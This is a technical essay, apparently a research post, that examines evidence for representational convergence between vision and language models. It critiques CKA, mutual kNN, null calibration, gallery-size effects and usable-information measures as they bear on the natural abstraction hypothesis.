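Two views can have a lot of mutual information without sharing any variable exactly. Let $X_1$ be +1 if the picture shows water and −1 otherwise, and let $X_2$ be +1 if the caption mentions water and −1 otherwise. Suppose that each variable takes both values equally often and that the two agree 90% of the time. They disagree when, for example, a caption leaves out a visible river or mentions a lake that is out of frame.

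Before you read the caption, you have 1 bit of uncertainty about $X_1$. Afterwards you have

$$H(X_1\mid X_2)=-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47\text{ bits},$$

so the views share 0.53 bits. The correlation between them is $0.9-0.1=0.8$. For single units, CKA is the square of the correlation, which is 0.64.

No variable other than a constant can be computed exactly from both views, even though the match looks respectable. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent requires functions with $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ every time. A caption that mentions water ($X_2=+1$) sometimes goes with a picture that shows it ($X_1=+1$) and sometimes with one that doesn't ($X_1=-1$). Therefore $f_2(+1)$ must equal both $f_1(+1)$ and $f_1(-1)$, so $f_1$ has the same value whether or not the picture shows water.

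Using the picture's bit as an approximate summary gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, almost half of the total information. A hidden common cause works somewhat better. Two bits that each copy a third bit with a 5.3% error rate also agree 90% of the time, and they are independent given the third bit. Knowing only one of them leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the third bit.

One pair of views can have a lower similarity score than another but a much better natural latent. Suppose that a hidden bit, such as whether the scene is on the coast, influences 25 details of the picture and 25 details of a long description. Each detail matches the bit only 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote over the 25 details of either view recovers the bit 98% of the time, which leaves at most 0.13 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell's batches of coin flips work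 the same way. The coastal scene therefore has a nearly exact natural latent, yet the CKA between its two sets of details is only 0.40, compared with 0.64 for the pair of single bits, which has no good natural latent.

### Who decides what a caption mentions

People who write captions mention things that they have words for and expect readers to care about. A photograph of a cathedral records the texture of the paving stones and the shapes of the clouds, while its caption probably gives the building's name and perhaps a date. Human concepts have therefore already influenced which information the photograph and caption share.

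People chose what the captions mention, so agreement between the models is ambiguous. Perhaps cathedrals are a natural abstraction that people, language models and vision models have all found. Or perhaps the captions cover only human categories, and the score shows only that a vision model can also tell those categories apart. DINOv2 and MAE learned without labels or captions and still follow the trend, which slightly favours the first explanation. But this comparison can't show whether the models would agree about things that people don't mention, because the captions leave those things out.

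Huh and colleagues used a language model to shorten unusually detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and found that the more detailed versions aligned better with the pictures. This result fits the data processing inequality, which implies that a summary can't share more information with the picture than the full description does. However, longer captions also give the language model more tokens to average over, which might make its vectors more stable even if the extra words had little to do with the picture.

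### How much similarity chance produces

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeats the experiment with a correction for network width and depth, both of which can raise the score even between unrelated models. Since more capable models tend to be wider and deeper, scores could rise with capability even if the models had no more in common.

The effect of width comes from the numerator of CKA, the sum of squared covariances between the units of one network and the units of the other. Take two unrelated representations with $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated units of variance 1. The true covariances are all zero, but an estimate from $n$ stimuli misses zero by a random amount whose square averages $1/(n-1)$. There are $d_xd_y$ covariances, so the expected sum is

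$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}.$$

With 1,024 stimuli, 768 units in one network and 4,096 in the other, this comes to about 3,075 instead of zero. The denominator of CKA also grows with width, but not fast enough to cancel it. For two unrelated Gaussian representations of $d$ units each, CKA is roughly $d/(n+d)$, which is 0.5 for 1,024 units and 0.89 for 8,192 units, the widest in the experiment. Real networks spread their variance less evenly, which lowers the figure.

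CKA is inflated in the same way for networks that really are related. Gröger and colleagues prove that if you fix the number of stimuli and keep adding units of the same kind, the measured CKA approaches 1 however weak the true relation is. With enough noisy units, all stimuli are about equally far from one another in both networks. The two tables of inner products then look alike because each has large entries on its diagonal and entries near zero elsewhere.

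Mutual kNN is free of this problem, because its expected score for unrelated representations, $k/(n-1)$, doesn't depend on their width.

Depth inflates both scores, because researchers report the best match among all pairs of layers. A model with 24 layers and another with 32 give 768 pairs, while two models with two layers each give only four. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 768 would average 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four only about 1. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of independent scores is smaller. Without assuming independence, Gröger and colleagues prove an upper bound on the inflation that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs.

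Their correction, null calibration, estimates both effects by shuffling. They keep the pictures in order and reassign the captions at random, using the same reassignment for every layer of the language model. Then they recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest one. After a few hundred repetitions they have a collection of best scores from models whose items don't correspond, and they set a threshold $\tau$ at about the 95th percentile. If the real best score is $T$, the calibrated score is

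$$T_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09, and a raw score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14. Taking the maximum inside each shuffle is essential, because deeper models still scored higher when Gröger and colleagues corrected each pair of layers separately and then picked the best one.

They then measured how closely each score correlates with language-model capability, before and after calibration (see table). The Procrustes correlations are based on 48 pairs, and the others on all 204.

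| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA (a version with a correction for sample size) | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual kNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Calibration barely changed the mutual kNN trend, so Huh and colleagues' main result still holds. The very weak trend they saw in CKA needn't conflict with the raw correlation of 0.86, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how much.

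CKA does find agreement between picture models and text models: all 204 pairs scored significantly above their shuffled versions on CKA as well as on mutual kNN. Most of the growth in agreement with capability disappeared. Some may remain, since 0.45 is some way from zero, but the result for unbiased CKA suggests that little of the growth was real.

Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that counts only very close items and is sensitive to exactly how close they are. Its raw values were near 1, but after calibration they fell to about zero, and most model pairs scored no better than chance. So the models have similar sets of neighbours for each item, but the distances between those neighbours don't match across models. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They found the same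 contrast when they compared video models with language models, although the smaller video models showed no clear trend.

### Neighbours and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual kNN and CKA differ in two ways. Mutual kNN is local and ignores the size of distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical values. If one keeps its trend after calibration and the other loses it, either difference could be the reason. The paper therefore compares local and global scores of both kinds, those that ignore the size of distances and those that take it into account.

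The comparison still lacked a global score that did not depend on exact distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all 1,024 items, directly or through other items, using 1,023 links with the smallest possible total length. You et al. build one tree for each network and count the share of links that the two trees have in common. With shuffled captions, a single pair of layers would share about 0.2% of its links.

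After calibration, all 204 model pairs had significant similarity on both mutual kNN and the tree score, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores ranked the pairs almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that the models' agreement about which items are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

The tree captures less global structure than this suggests. Ties aside, it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and at most two items can share such a link. At least 512 of the 1,023 links therefore join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the two scores are bound to overlap. You et al. say that individual links need not be long and that the tree captures only one kind of global structure. They have shown that the models agree on some of the links that hold the whole collection together, but whether the models agree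 about its broad layout remains open.

To bring distances in, they kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

$\tilde D_X$ and $\tilde D_Y$ are the distances in the two networks, each divided by a typical large distance in that network. Here $\tau$ sets the tolerance and is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If one distance is 10% longer than the other, the weight is 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau=0.01$.

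At $\tau=1$ the local score kept 85.6% of its original value and the global score 83.0%. At 0.1 they kept 39.2% and 34.9%, and at 0.01 less than 6% each. Part of this drop comes from the measure itself, because a stricter tolerance lowers the weight of every imperfect match. You et al. therefore tested separately whether larger models still agree more than smaller ones. Within each model family, they computed the rank correlation between model size and score, which wouldn't change if a stricter tolerance multiplied every score by the same factor.

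| Models that vary in size | Score | No distances | $\tau=1$ | $\tau=0.1$ | $\tau=0.01$ | $\tau=0.0001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Local | 0.913 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.269 | 0.293 |
| Language | Global | 0.770 | 0.645 | 0.388 | 0.353 | 0.128 |
| Vision | Local | 0.755 | 0.775 | 0.707 | 0.623 | 0.363 |
| Vision | Global | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.722 | 0.590 | −0.174 |

The trends weaken from $\tau=1$ to the strictest setting, and the change is statistically significant in all four rows. But the strictest setting isn't very informative. It counts only distances within about a hundredth of a per cent of each other, which are mostly coincidences, and that noise would weaken any trend. The column for $\tau=0.1$ is more useful, because over a third of the score remains there. In that column, the trend with language-model size falls to about half or three-fifths of its value at $\tau=1$,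 while the trend with vision-model size hardly changes on the local score and falls only moderately on the global one. Larger vision models do seem to match language models somewhat better on approximate distances.

You et al. found a similar pattern when they compared cosine similarities instead of distances, when they estimated distances along the curved shape of the data, and when they replaced the pictures with videos. The mismatch in distances is therefore probably real, at least for models of this kind.

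It is not much of a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the redundancy condition doesn't involve distances. The agreement about neighbours is more interesting, but only because the networks had separate views.

### What the shuffled comparison excludes

Shuffling the captions changes which caption is paired with which picture and leaves everything else the same. If two models score higher with the correct pairing than with shuffled ones, their representations are therefore not independent. When one model sees only the pictures and the other sees only the captions, their agreement also can't come solely from details found only in the pictures or only in the captions.

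Two models can pass a test against shuffled pairs while sharing very little information. If the water bits agreed 55% of the time instead of 90%, they would share 0.007 bits of information and their CKA would be 0.01. With 1,024 items, the test would still detect the relation about nine times out of ten. The 204 significant results show that image and text models have something in common, but the results could be significant even if the models shared very little.

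The size of the mutual kNN score gives a better idea of how much the models share, but crude agreement can produce it. Suppose that both models sort the 1,024 items into the same 16 groups of 64, perhaps portraits, maps, buildings and sports, but agree about nothing within each group. An item's ten nearest neighbours in each model are then a random choice from the 63 other members of its group, and the expected overlap is 10/63, or 0.16. That is the highest score Huh and colleagues reported, and it would take only 4 bits of shared information per item. Better models might score higher only because they sort the items into smaller groups.

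Nobody has shown that the real models behave like this, and the pictures surely don't fall into 16 equal groups. But you could test for it by shuffling captions only within a group, so that a portrait always gets the caption of another portrait. If the models' similarity score were still higher than the shuffled scores, their similarity would have to reflect more than the type of picture. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles like this for clustered data, because ordinary shuffles assume that all items are interchangeable. They used ordinary shuffles in their main comparison.

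The shuffle also doesn't show where the agreement came from. An untrained vision model responds to brightness, and captions sometimes mention that it is night, so two untrained models might also beat their shuffled scores. The comparison included no untrained models. The rise with capability suggests that at least part of the agreement comes from learning, but it doesn't distinguish learning about the world from learning from overlapping training data.

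Even if learning explains all of the similarity, we still don't know which variable the models share. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem, an old difficulty in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs in response to horses and also to cows on dark nights, its correlation with these things doesn't settle whether it represents horses or "horses or cows on dark nights". The paper argues that methods based on covariance, including those behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, can't resolve this, and it suggests analysing what a representation does in a task. The Wikipedia pictures raise the same problem. If nearly every picture of a stadium also shows a crowd, and its caption names a football club, two models can agree on all the neighbours even if one represents the building and the other the sport. Telling these cases apart would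 require pictures of empty stadiums and of football in the street.

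## What happens to the scores when the stimuli change

The 2024 experiment compared image and text models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept those pictures but searched for their neighbours in collections up to 15,000 times larger. Agreement between the models on each picture's closest neighbours almost vanished, while agreement on its broad neighbourhood stayed the same.

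### Neighbours among 15 million items

Koepke and colleagues use the word "gallery" for the collection from which an item's neighbours are drawn. In 2024 the gallery was the same 1,024 items. They replaced it with a million captioned pictures from Wikipedia and then with 15 million from the web. They removed duplicates because any model would put two copies of a picture together. Their main comparison paired the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

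With $k=10$, mutual kNN fell from 0.135 in the smallest gallery to 0.008 in the largest. With $k=1$, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001, or from about 59 matches in 1,024 to about one.

According to the paper, the scores were higher with small galleries because the models had few alternatives to match. For a photograph of a car, if a small gallery contains only one other car, that car is the nearest neighbour in both models because everything else is even less similar. In a large gallery with thousands of cars, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. Both neighbours are closer than before, but they no longer match.

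The score held steady when $k$ stayed at one hundredth of the gallery's size, but very crude agreement would be enough to produce this result. Suppose again that two models sort all items into the same 16 groups and agree about nothing within them. With 15 million items, each group has 937,500 members. The expected overlap at $k=10$ is 10/937,500, or about 0.00001, but at $k=150{,}000$ it is 150,000/937,500, or 0.16, the same as with 1,024 items at $k=10$. The measured score of 0.008 is hundreds of times higher than 0.00001, so the real models may share much finer distinctions than 16 groups. But Koepke and colleagues report that the matches left in the large galleries were mostly near-duplicates that their filter had missed.

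This changes the meaning of Gröger and colleagues' conclusion, drawn from their calibrated scores, that models converge on local neighbourhoods. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the gallery, and 1% of the largest gallery is 150,000 items, which is too many to call local.

A larger gallery doesn't necessarily cause a large drop in mutual kNN. As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared models of the same modality, either two vision models or two language models. As the gallery grew to a million items, two sizes of OpenLLaMA kept a score between 0.59 and 0.62 at $k=1$, and two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. This control doesn't show why image and text models diverge, though, because two models that receive the same picture can match on details that no caption mentions.

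The scores also fell with other vision and language models, and when Koepke and colleagues reselected the best layers for each gallery. Replacing the Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of about 480 words raised the scores but didn't prevent the fall. Smaller experiments on video and sound, with galleries of up to 100,000 items, showed the same pattern.

### Several captions for one picture

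The original experiment gave each image one caption. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image. As they added captions, mutual kNN at $k=10$ fell from 0.110 to 0.008. When they instead added images for each caption, up to 12, it fell from 0.119 to 0.012.

We can learn little about the models from these falls. Once a picture has 11 captions, the nearest neighbours of one caption are mostly the other ten, while the nearest neighbours of the picture are still other pictures. The overlap therefore shrinks even if neither model arranges anything differently. Koepke and colleagues confirmed this with CKA and RSA, which barely changed. CKA stayed between 0.47 and 0.50 as they added captions, and between 0.63 and 0.66 as they added images.

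Extra captions can also make a comparison more accurate. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, treats a caption's representation as the sum of two parts: the average over all captions that people might write for the scene, and a deviation due to this caption's wording and emphasis. If the deviations are unrelated between captions and unrelated to the picture, then

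$$\text{CKA}_{\text{observed}}=\text{CKA}^{*}\cdot A_{\text{image}}\cdot A_{\text{text}},\qquad A_{\text{text}}=\frac{\lVert B\rVert_F}{\lVert B+W/r\rVert_F}.$$

$\text{CKA}^{*}$ is the score for the averages, $B$ is the covariance of those averages across scenes, $W$ is the covariance of the deviations, and $r$ is the number of captions whose representations are averaged. $A_{\text{image}}$ is the corresponding factor for the pictures, and it equals 1 if each scene has only one picture. If a text representation has a single unit, and $B$ and $W$ are both 1, then $A_{\text{text}}$ is 0.5 with one caption and 0.83 with five. A true score of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.30 with one caption and 0.50 with five.

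Kutlu tested the formula on video clips with 20 captions each. Its predictions from two captions per clip matched the CKA measured with 6, 12 and 18 captions to within 0.004 on average. A small sentence encoder had a higher raw score than every language model with 7 billion parameters, but on the video clips it fell behind the Pythia family of language models after correction. Part of its raw lead came from giving similar representations to different captions of the same scene.

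### Newer language models

Huh and colleagues found that better language models agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues fitted a straight line relating capability to agreement in 19 of the older models, then used it to predict the agreement scores of 36 newer ones. Their version of $R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the new models' average score, and negative for worse ones. $R^2$ was 0.30 when they measured capability by common-sense questions and 0.49 when they measured it by prediction of Wikipedia text. With four tests of knowledge and reasoning, it ranged from −0.58 to −1.75.

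A negative $R^2$ means that the old line predicts the newer models poorly, but they could still follow a flatter or lower line. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, old and new, against a later vision model, DINOv3. On the Wikipedia pictures, the language models' agreement with DINOv3 had a correlation of 0.46 with their general knowledge scores. On a dataset with long, careful captions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length. The quality of the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length. Scores on school mathematics had no significant correlation with agreement on these captions.

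Herbst and colleagues used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, about a hundredth of the set, so their trend concerns broad neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues found no trend with capability at $k=10$ in the gallery of a million, but the trend returned when they raised $k$ to a hundredth of the gallery. Better language models may well agree more with vision models about what kind of thing a picture shows, but there is no sign yet that they agree more about fine detail.

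### Categories and the detail within them

To separate categories from detail, Koepke and colleagues used ImageNet's class labels, such as dog breeds, and had a language model describe each picture at several lengths. They used the agreement between pairs of vision models as a realistic maximum against which to compare the agreement between vision and text models.

| Score | Image–text agreement as a share of vision–vision agreement |
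|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| RSA over all pictures | 51–58% |
| RSA within each class | 77–85% |
| RSA between class averages | 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair) |

Image and text models agree fairly well on which pictures within a class resemble each other, such as which beagles look alike. RSA within each class is far higher than RSA across all pictures, which fits badly with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the two kinds of model agree on categories but organise the detail within them differently. With a thousand classes, nearly all pairs of pictures come from different classes, so the low overall score mostly reflects comparisons such as whether a particular beagle is closer to a particular teapot or a particular lorry.

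They also recomputed RSA using only the largest principal components of each representation. Agreement between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA peaked at 0.75 with three components and fell to 0.55 with all components. CKA fell by only 0.01, because those three components had 80% of its weight. Adding the smaller components lowered the agreement between two vision models by only 0.02, so those components were not just noise.

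Herbst and colleagues found that neighbour agreement on the Wikipedia pictures needed about 100 principal components and collapsed under much stronger compression, so it would be wrong to infer that image and text models share only three directions. Still, 100 components are a small part of language-model representations, which have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions.

### One shared representation or shared summaries

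The results from large galleries give no evidence that image and text models increasingly agree about neighbours at every scale, as they should if they were converging on one complete representation of the world. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion because linear maps fail to align the two kinds of representation. It attributes this failure to differences in what pictures and text contain, and so predicts that it will persist in larger models, though it says that partial alignment probably exists.

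The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts less agreement, because under it learners share only the information that is redundant between the picture and the caption. Both usually make it clear that the picture shows a car, but only the picture shows the angle of the front wheels. The hypothesis therefore predicts, roughly, agreement about cars in general but not about wheel angles.

This success is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because half of the prediction could hardly have failed. The data processing inequality already rules out agreement about details that the caption gives no clue to. The other half would have failed if agreement at one hundredth of the gallery had dropped to chance as the gallery grew, and that would have left the hypothesis with little to explain.

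A harder test would separate redundant information from coarse information, since the hypothesis concerns only redundancy. The name on a ship's hull is a fine detail, but it is redundant if the caption repeats it. It would count against the hypothesis if many such details were plain in both the image and the caption, but predictors of the same kind could recover them from the language models and not from capable vision models. Koepke and colleagues didn't fit predictors for named variables. Their closest evidence is that agreement between image and text models stopped rising once descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, although language models still agreed closely with one another about longer descriptions. Image and text models may contain the same details but weight them differently, like the two networks in the three-coin world that shared $S$ but scored 0.01, or the later words of a long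 description may add little new information.

Huh and colleagues had suggested in 2024 that agreement between pictures and text would have a limit, though they left open whether it would matter in practice. Three months before the paper by Koepke and colleagues was published, its co-author Alexei Efros objected in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that the Wikipedia pictures and captions contained very similar information by design. Neither he nor Huh and colleagues said how agreement would depend on the size of the gallery. Wentworth didn't say where agreement between pictures and text should stop when he stated the natural abstraction hypothesis in 2021, so the favourable reading of this result was made after the fact.

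Better evidence for that reading comes from an experiment that varied what a text model had to retain. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) trained text encoders on photographs with five captions each. One encoder learned to give similar vectors to different captions of the same photograph, which rewards keeping what the captions have in common. Another learned to match fragments of a single caption, and a third learned to predict the next word. They then compared each encoder with an image encoder trained without text.

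| Training of the text encoder | Mutual kNN with the image encoder | Share of the text representation explained by the scene |
|---|---|---|
| Match different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 80% |
| Match fragments of one caption | 0.047 | 66% |
| Predict the next word | 0.042 | 61% |
| None | 0.010 (chance) | – |

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that the more a text encoder's output depends on the wording of a particular caption, the less closely it can match any image encoder. The mean squared error after the best rotation is at least $2d(1-\rho)$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\rho$ is the share of variation explained by the scene, taken from whichever encoder has the smaller share. With 32 dimensions, the minimum error between the best text encoder and DINOv2 is 12.6. They measured an error of 33.5, so we can't conclude from this bound that differences in wording between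 captions explain most of the mismatch.

So information that several captions share does seem to be the kind that matches across modalities. But the experiment raises a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which says that a wide range of learners find such summaries. The encoder that predicted the next word, as ordinary language models do, used much more of its representation for wording. On the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures, a 109-million-parameter encoder that matched different texts about the same web image scored 0.184, while the best language model tested, with 72 billion parameters, scored 0.154.

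### From one dataset to another

A similarity score would be more useful if a high value on one dataset implied a high value on others. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2024) tested whether this holds using 64 vision models and 23 datasets, including everyday objects, textures, aircraft and medical scans. They computed CKA for the pairs of models on each dataset and correlated these scores between datasets. The average correlation was 0.756.

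So if two models are more alike than most on one dataset, they usually are on another. For a typical pair of datasets, squaring the correlation shows that the scores on one account for about 57% of the variation in the scores on the other. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that the scores stay the same, though. If three pairs of models score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on photographs of animals and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on medical scans, the correlation is 1. Ciernik and colleagues found that scores varied between datasets, most of all for pairs of models with moderate similarity. Scores on aircraft images and medical scans correlated weakly with scores on most other datasets.

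The consistency of similarity scores across datasets depended more on the training objective than on architecture or size. Scores were most consistent among models that learned from pictures without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels and captions tie a model to particular categories, which may be of little use on a dataset that lacks them. This fits a weaker alternative to the natural abstraction hypothesis, described in the essay *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*. On this view, learners converge on similar concepts when they face similar environments and pressures, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar body shapes. The convergence may break down when the environments or pressures change.

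### Similarity already present in the inputs

Some agreement between networks comes from the stimuli. Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and most networks will give them similar activations in the first layers, even without training. A wide layer of random weights roughly preserves the relative sizes of the inner products between its inputs. Two such layers therefore roughly reproduce the similarities between the inputs, so their CKA score is high.

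Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated this in the first layer of some image classifiers, using 20 small pictures. They made two random networks by adding a lot of noise to a trained network's weights. The CKA between these two networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy trained further on similar pictures.

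Their remedy was to subtract from each network's table of similarities, $K$, the part that the table of pixel similarities, $K^0$, can predict:

$$K_{\text{adjusted}}=K-\hat\alpha K^0,$$

where $\hat\alpha$ is the multiple that leaves the smallest remainder. After this adjustment, the random networks scored 0.43 and the trained ones 0.72, which is the order one would expect. The adjustment helped mainly in early layers. In the deepest layers they tested, neither version of CKA could distinguish related trained networks from random ones.

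Shuffling the stimuli, as in null calibration, doesn't remove this kind of similarity. When two networks receive the same pictures, shuffling destroys the match in pixel structure too, so the real score is still higher than the shuffled scores. The adjustment, however, can remove similarity that matters. For example, whether a photograph shows day or night is redundant across its patches, but it also has a large effect on pixel similarity. The adjustment would therefore lower the score of two networks that had both learned to represent it.

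### Variables that never vary

Every similarity score depends only on the activations that two networks produce for the stimuli tested. If a variable is constant across those stimuli, a network that represents it and one that ignores it can get the same score against a third network.

Suppose that network A represents the speed and temperature of gears, while B represents only their temperature. If the two variables are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the CKA between A and B is $1/\sqrt2$, or 0.71. If the stimuli include only gears that turn at 5 radians per second, A's speed unit has the same value for every gear. Subtracting the mean turns that unit into a column of zeros, and the CKA becomes 1. Null calibration can't reveal that B doesn't represent speed, because it reuses the same activations.

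Speed could also vary but always rise and fall with temperature. The score would then be as misleading as the one for the four selected stimuli in the three-coin world.

A bigger gallery adds more cars in more poses, but it may leave the same variables correlated. In most outdoor photographs, light comes from above, so a bump in a wall is bright at the top and a dent is bright at the bottom. One vision model might represent whether the surface bulges outwards, and another only where the bright edge is. Their representations could match on almost every ordinary photograph of a wall, and you would need photographs of walls lit from below to find out that they represent different things.

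## Computing one model's representation from another's

Two vision models can get a high similarity score on ordinary photographs even if one represents whether a wall bulges and the other represents only where the wall's bright edge is. A more direct comparison is to try to compute one model's activations from the other's, or to compute the same named variable from both. The result depends on which computations you allow. Information-theoretic measures allow any computation, however complicated, so they give the same answer for almost any two networks.

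### Information that a given predictor can use

Suppose a unit's activation is $Z=0.001X$, where $X$ is the brightness of a pixel and can take any value in some range. Multiplying the exact value of $Z$ by 1,000 recovers every digit of $X$. There is no limit to the number of digits, so the mutual information between $X$ and $Z$ is infinite. The same is true of nearly any noiseless unit whose activation varies smoothly with a continuous input, whether or not the network is trained.

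Adding noise makes the mutual information finite, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. If $X$ is Gaussian with variance 1 and a unit copies it with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the mutual information is $\tfrac12\log_2(1+1/\sigma^2)$ bits. That is 3.3 bits at $\sigma=0.1$ and 10 bits at $\sigma=0.001$. The real network has no noise, so there is no correct value of $\sigma$.

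With a finite stimulus set, the result is finite but no more useful, because any network that gives each of 1,024 pictures its own activation vector scores $\log_2 1024=10$ bits, whether or not it has been trained.

Xu and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2020, and Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, apply it to comparisons between networks. You first choose a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear ones. Each predictor $f$ takes a representation $z$ and assigns a probability $f[z](y)$ to every possible value $y$ of the target. Then

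$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\big[-\log_2 f[Z](Y)\big].$$

$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$ is the average penalty of the best predictor in the family $\mathcal V$. The penalty is zero when a predictor gives the true answer a probability of 1, and 1 bit when it gives the true answer a probability of one half. The usable information about $Y$ in $Z$, written $I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to Y)$, is the lowest average penalty the family can achieve without any input, minus $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid Z)$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

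In the three-coin world, the representation $(SN_1,N_1)$ has 0 bits of usable information about $S$ for linear predictors and 1 bit for predictors that can multiply two units.

Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow as a network processes its input. A layer that multiplies the two units of $(SN_1,N_1)$ raises the linearly usable information about $S$ from 0 bits to 1, although $S$ was already recoverable from those units. A measured value therefore applies only to one layer and one family of predictors.

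Even a map from a restricted family has to be tested on new stimuli. A linear readout from 4,096 units can usually fit any list of 1,024 numbers exactly, so its success on the stimuli it was fitted to is no evidence that the network represents anything.

### What an average over targets leaves out

Linear CKA is already a statement about linear predictors. Harvey and colleagues showed that it equals the normalised average agreement between two networks' readouts of random targets, and their derivation also reveals how much the score depends on the cost of a readout. For a target $z$ with one number per stimulus, and a matrix $A$ of activations for $M$ stimuli, they choose the weights $w$ that maximise

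$$\frac1M z^\top A w-\frac12\,w^\top(aC+bI)\,w,$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the units. The first term rewards a readout that follows the target. The constant $a$ sets the penalty on a strong output signal, and $b$ sets the penalty on large weights.

Linear CKA is the case $a=0$, which penalizes only large weights. A unit with a third of the amplitude needs three times the weight to produce the same signal, so small units contribute little. With $b=0$, amplitude no longer matters, and the average becomes the mean squared canonical correlation. The pair of three-coin networks with a CKA of 0.99 scores 0.5 on that measure, and 0.76 if the two penalties are equal. Each value assumes a different penalty for reading a small unit, so none of them is the true similarity of the two networks.

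The targets are a bigger problem for anyone interested in a particular variable. Harvey and colleagues derive the best and worst agreement over all targets of length 1. These are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $\tfrac12(K_AK_B+K_BK_A)$, where $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the networks' tables of inner products between stimuli, adjusted for the penalties.

In the captioned-picture example, one bit records whether the picture shows water and the other records whether the caption mentions it. The bits agree 90% of the time and have a CKA of 0.64. If each table is scaled to have a norm of 1, the best target has an agreement of 0.72, the worst has −0.08, and every target at right angles to both has zero. The two non-zero values add up to the CKA. The worst target is +1 when only the picture shows water, −1 when only the caption mentions it, and 0 when the bits agree. For this target, the readouts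 from the picture and the caption point in opposite directions. Because CKA is a sum over many independent targets, it can be high even when one target has zero or negative agreement.

Harvey and colleagues' formula also works for other collections of targets. If someone had a list of variables that are redundant in the environment, they could average over those alone. The result would still depend on the penalties, but it would concern the variables the hypothesis is about.

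Harvey and colleagues also prove a general version of what Cloos and colleagues saw in the monkey data. A small Procrustes distance (the gap that remains after the best rotation) guarantees that the readouts are close on average. Readouts that are close on average guarantee a small Procrustes distance only if the two tables differ in just a few dimensions, because many small mismatches can add up to a large distance while hardly affecting the average readout.

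### Reconstructing one network from the other

Almudévar and Ortega use the second network's activations as the target. They call two representations similar if each contains everything that the other contains about the input. In practice, they look for the map $\psi$ in a chosen family that best predicts representation $B$ from representation $A$, and they compute the share of variance it explains:

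$$S_{\mathcal V}(A\to B)=1-\frac{\min_{\psi\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\lVert B-\psi(A)\rVert^2}{\text{Var}(B)}.$$

They then do the same from $B$ to $A$ and keep the lower value. The link to usable information comes from assuming that each predictor outputs a bell curve of fixed width around its guess, which turns the logarithmic penalty into squared error, apart from constants.

Prediction needs to be tested in both directions because one representation can contain the other. If $A$ is $(S,N_1)$ and $B$ is $S$ alone, $A$ predicts $B$ perfectly, but $B$ predicts only half the variance of $A$.

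Enlarging the family of maps cannot lower the similarity, because the larger family still contains the best map from the smaller one. The table shows this for two pairs of representations from earlier examples. The first pair is a representation with two equal columns and a copy of it with one column stretched tenfold. The second is the two recodings from the three-coin world.

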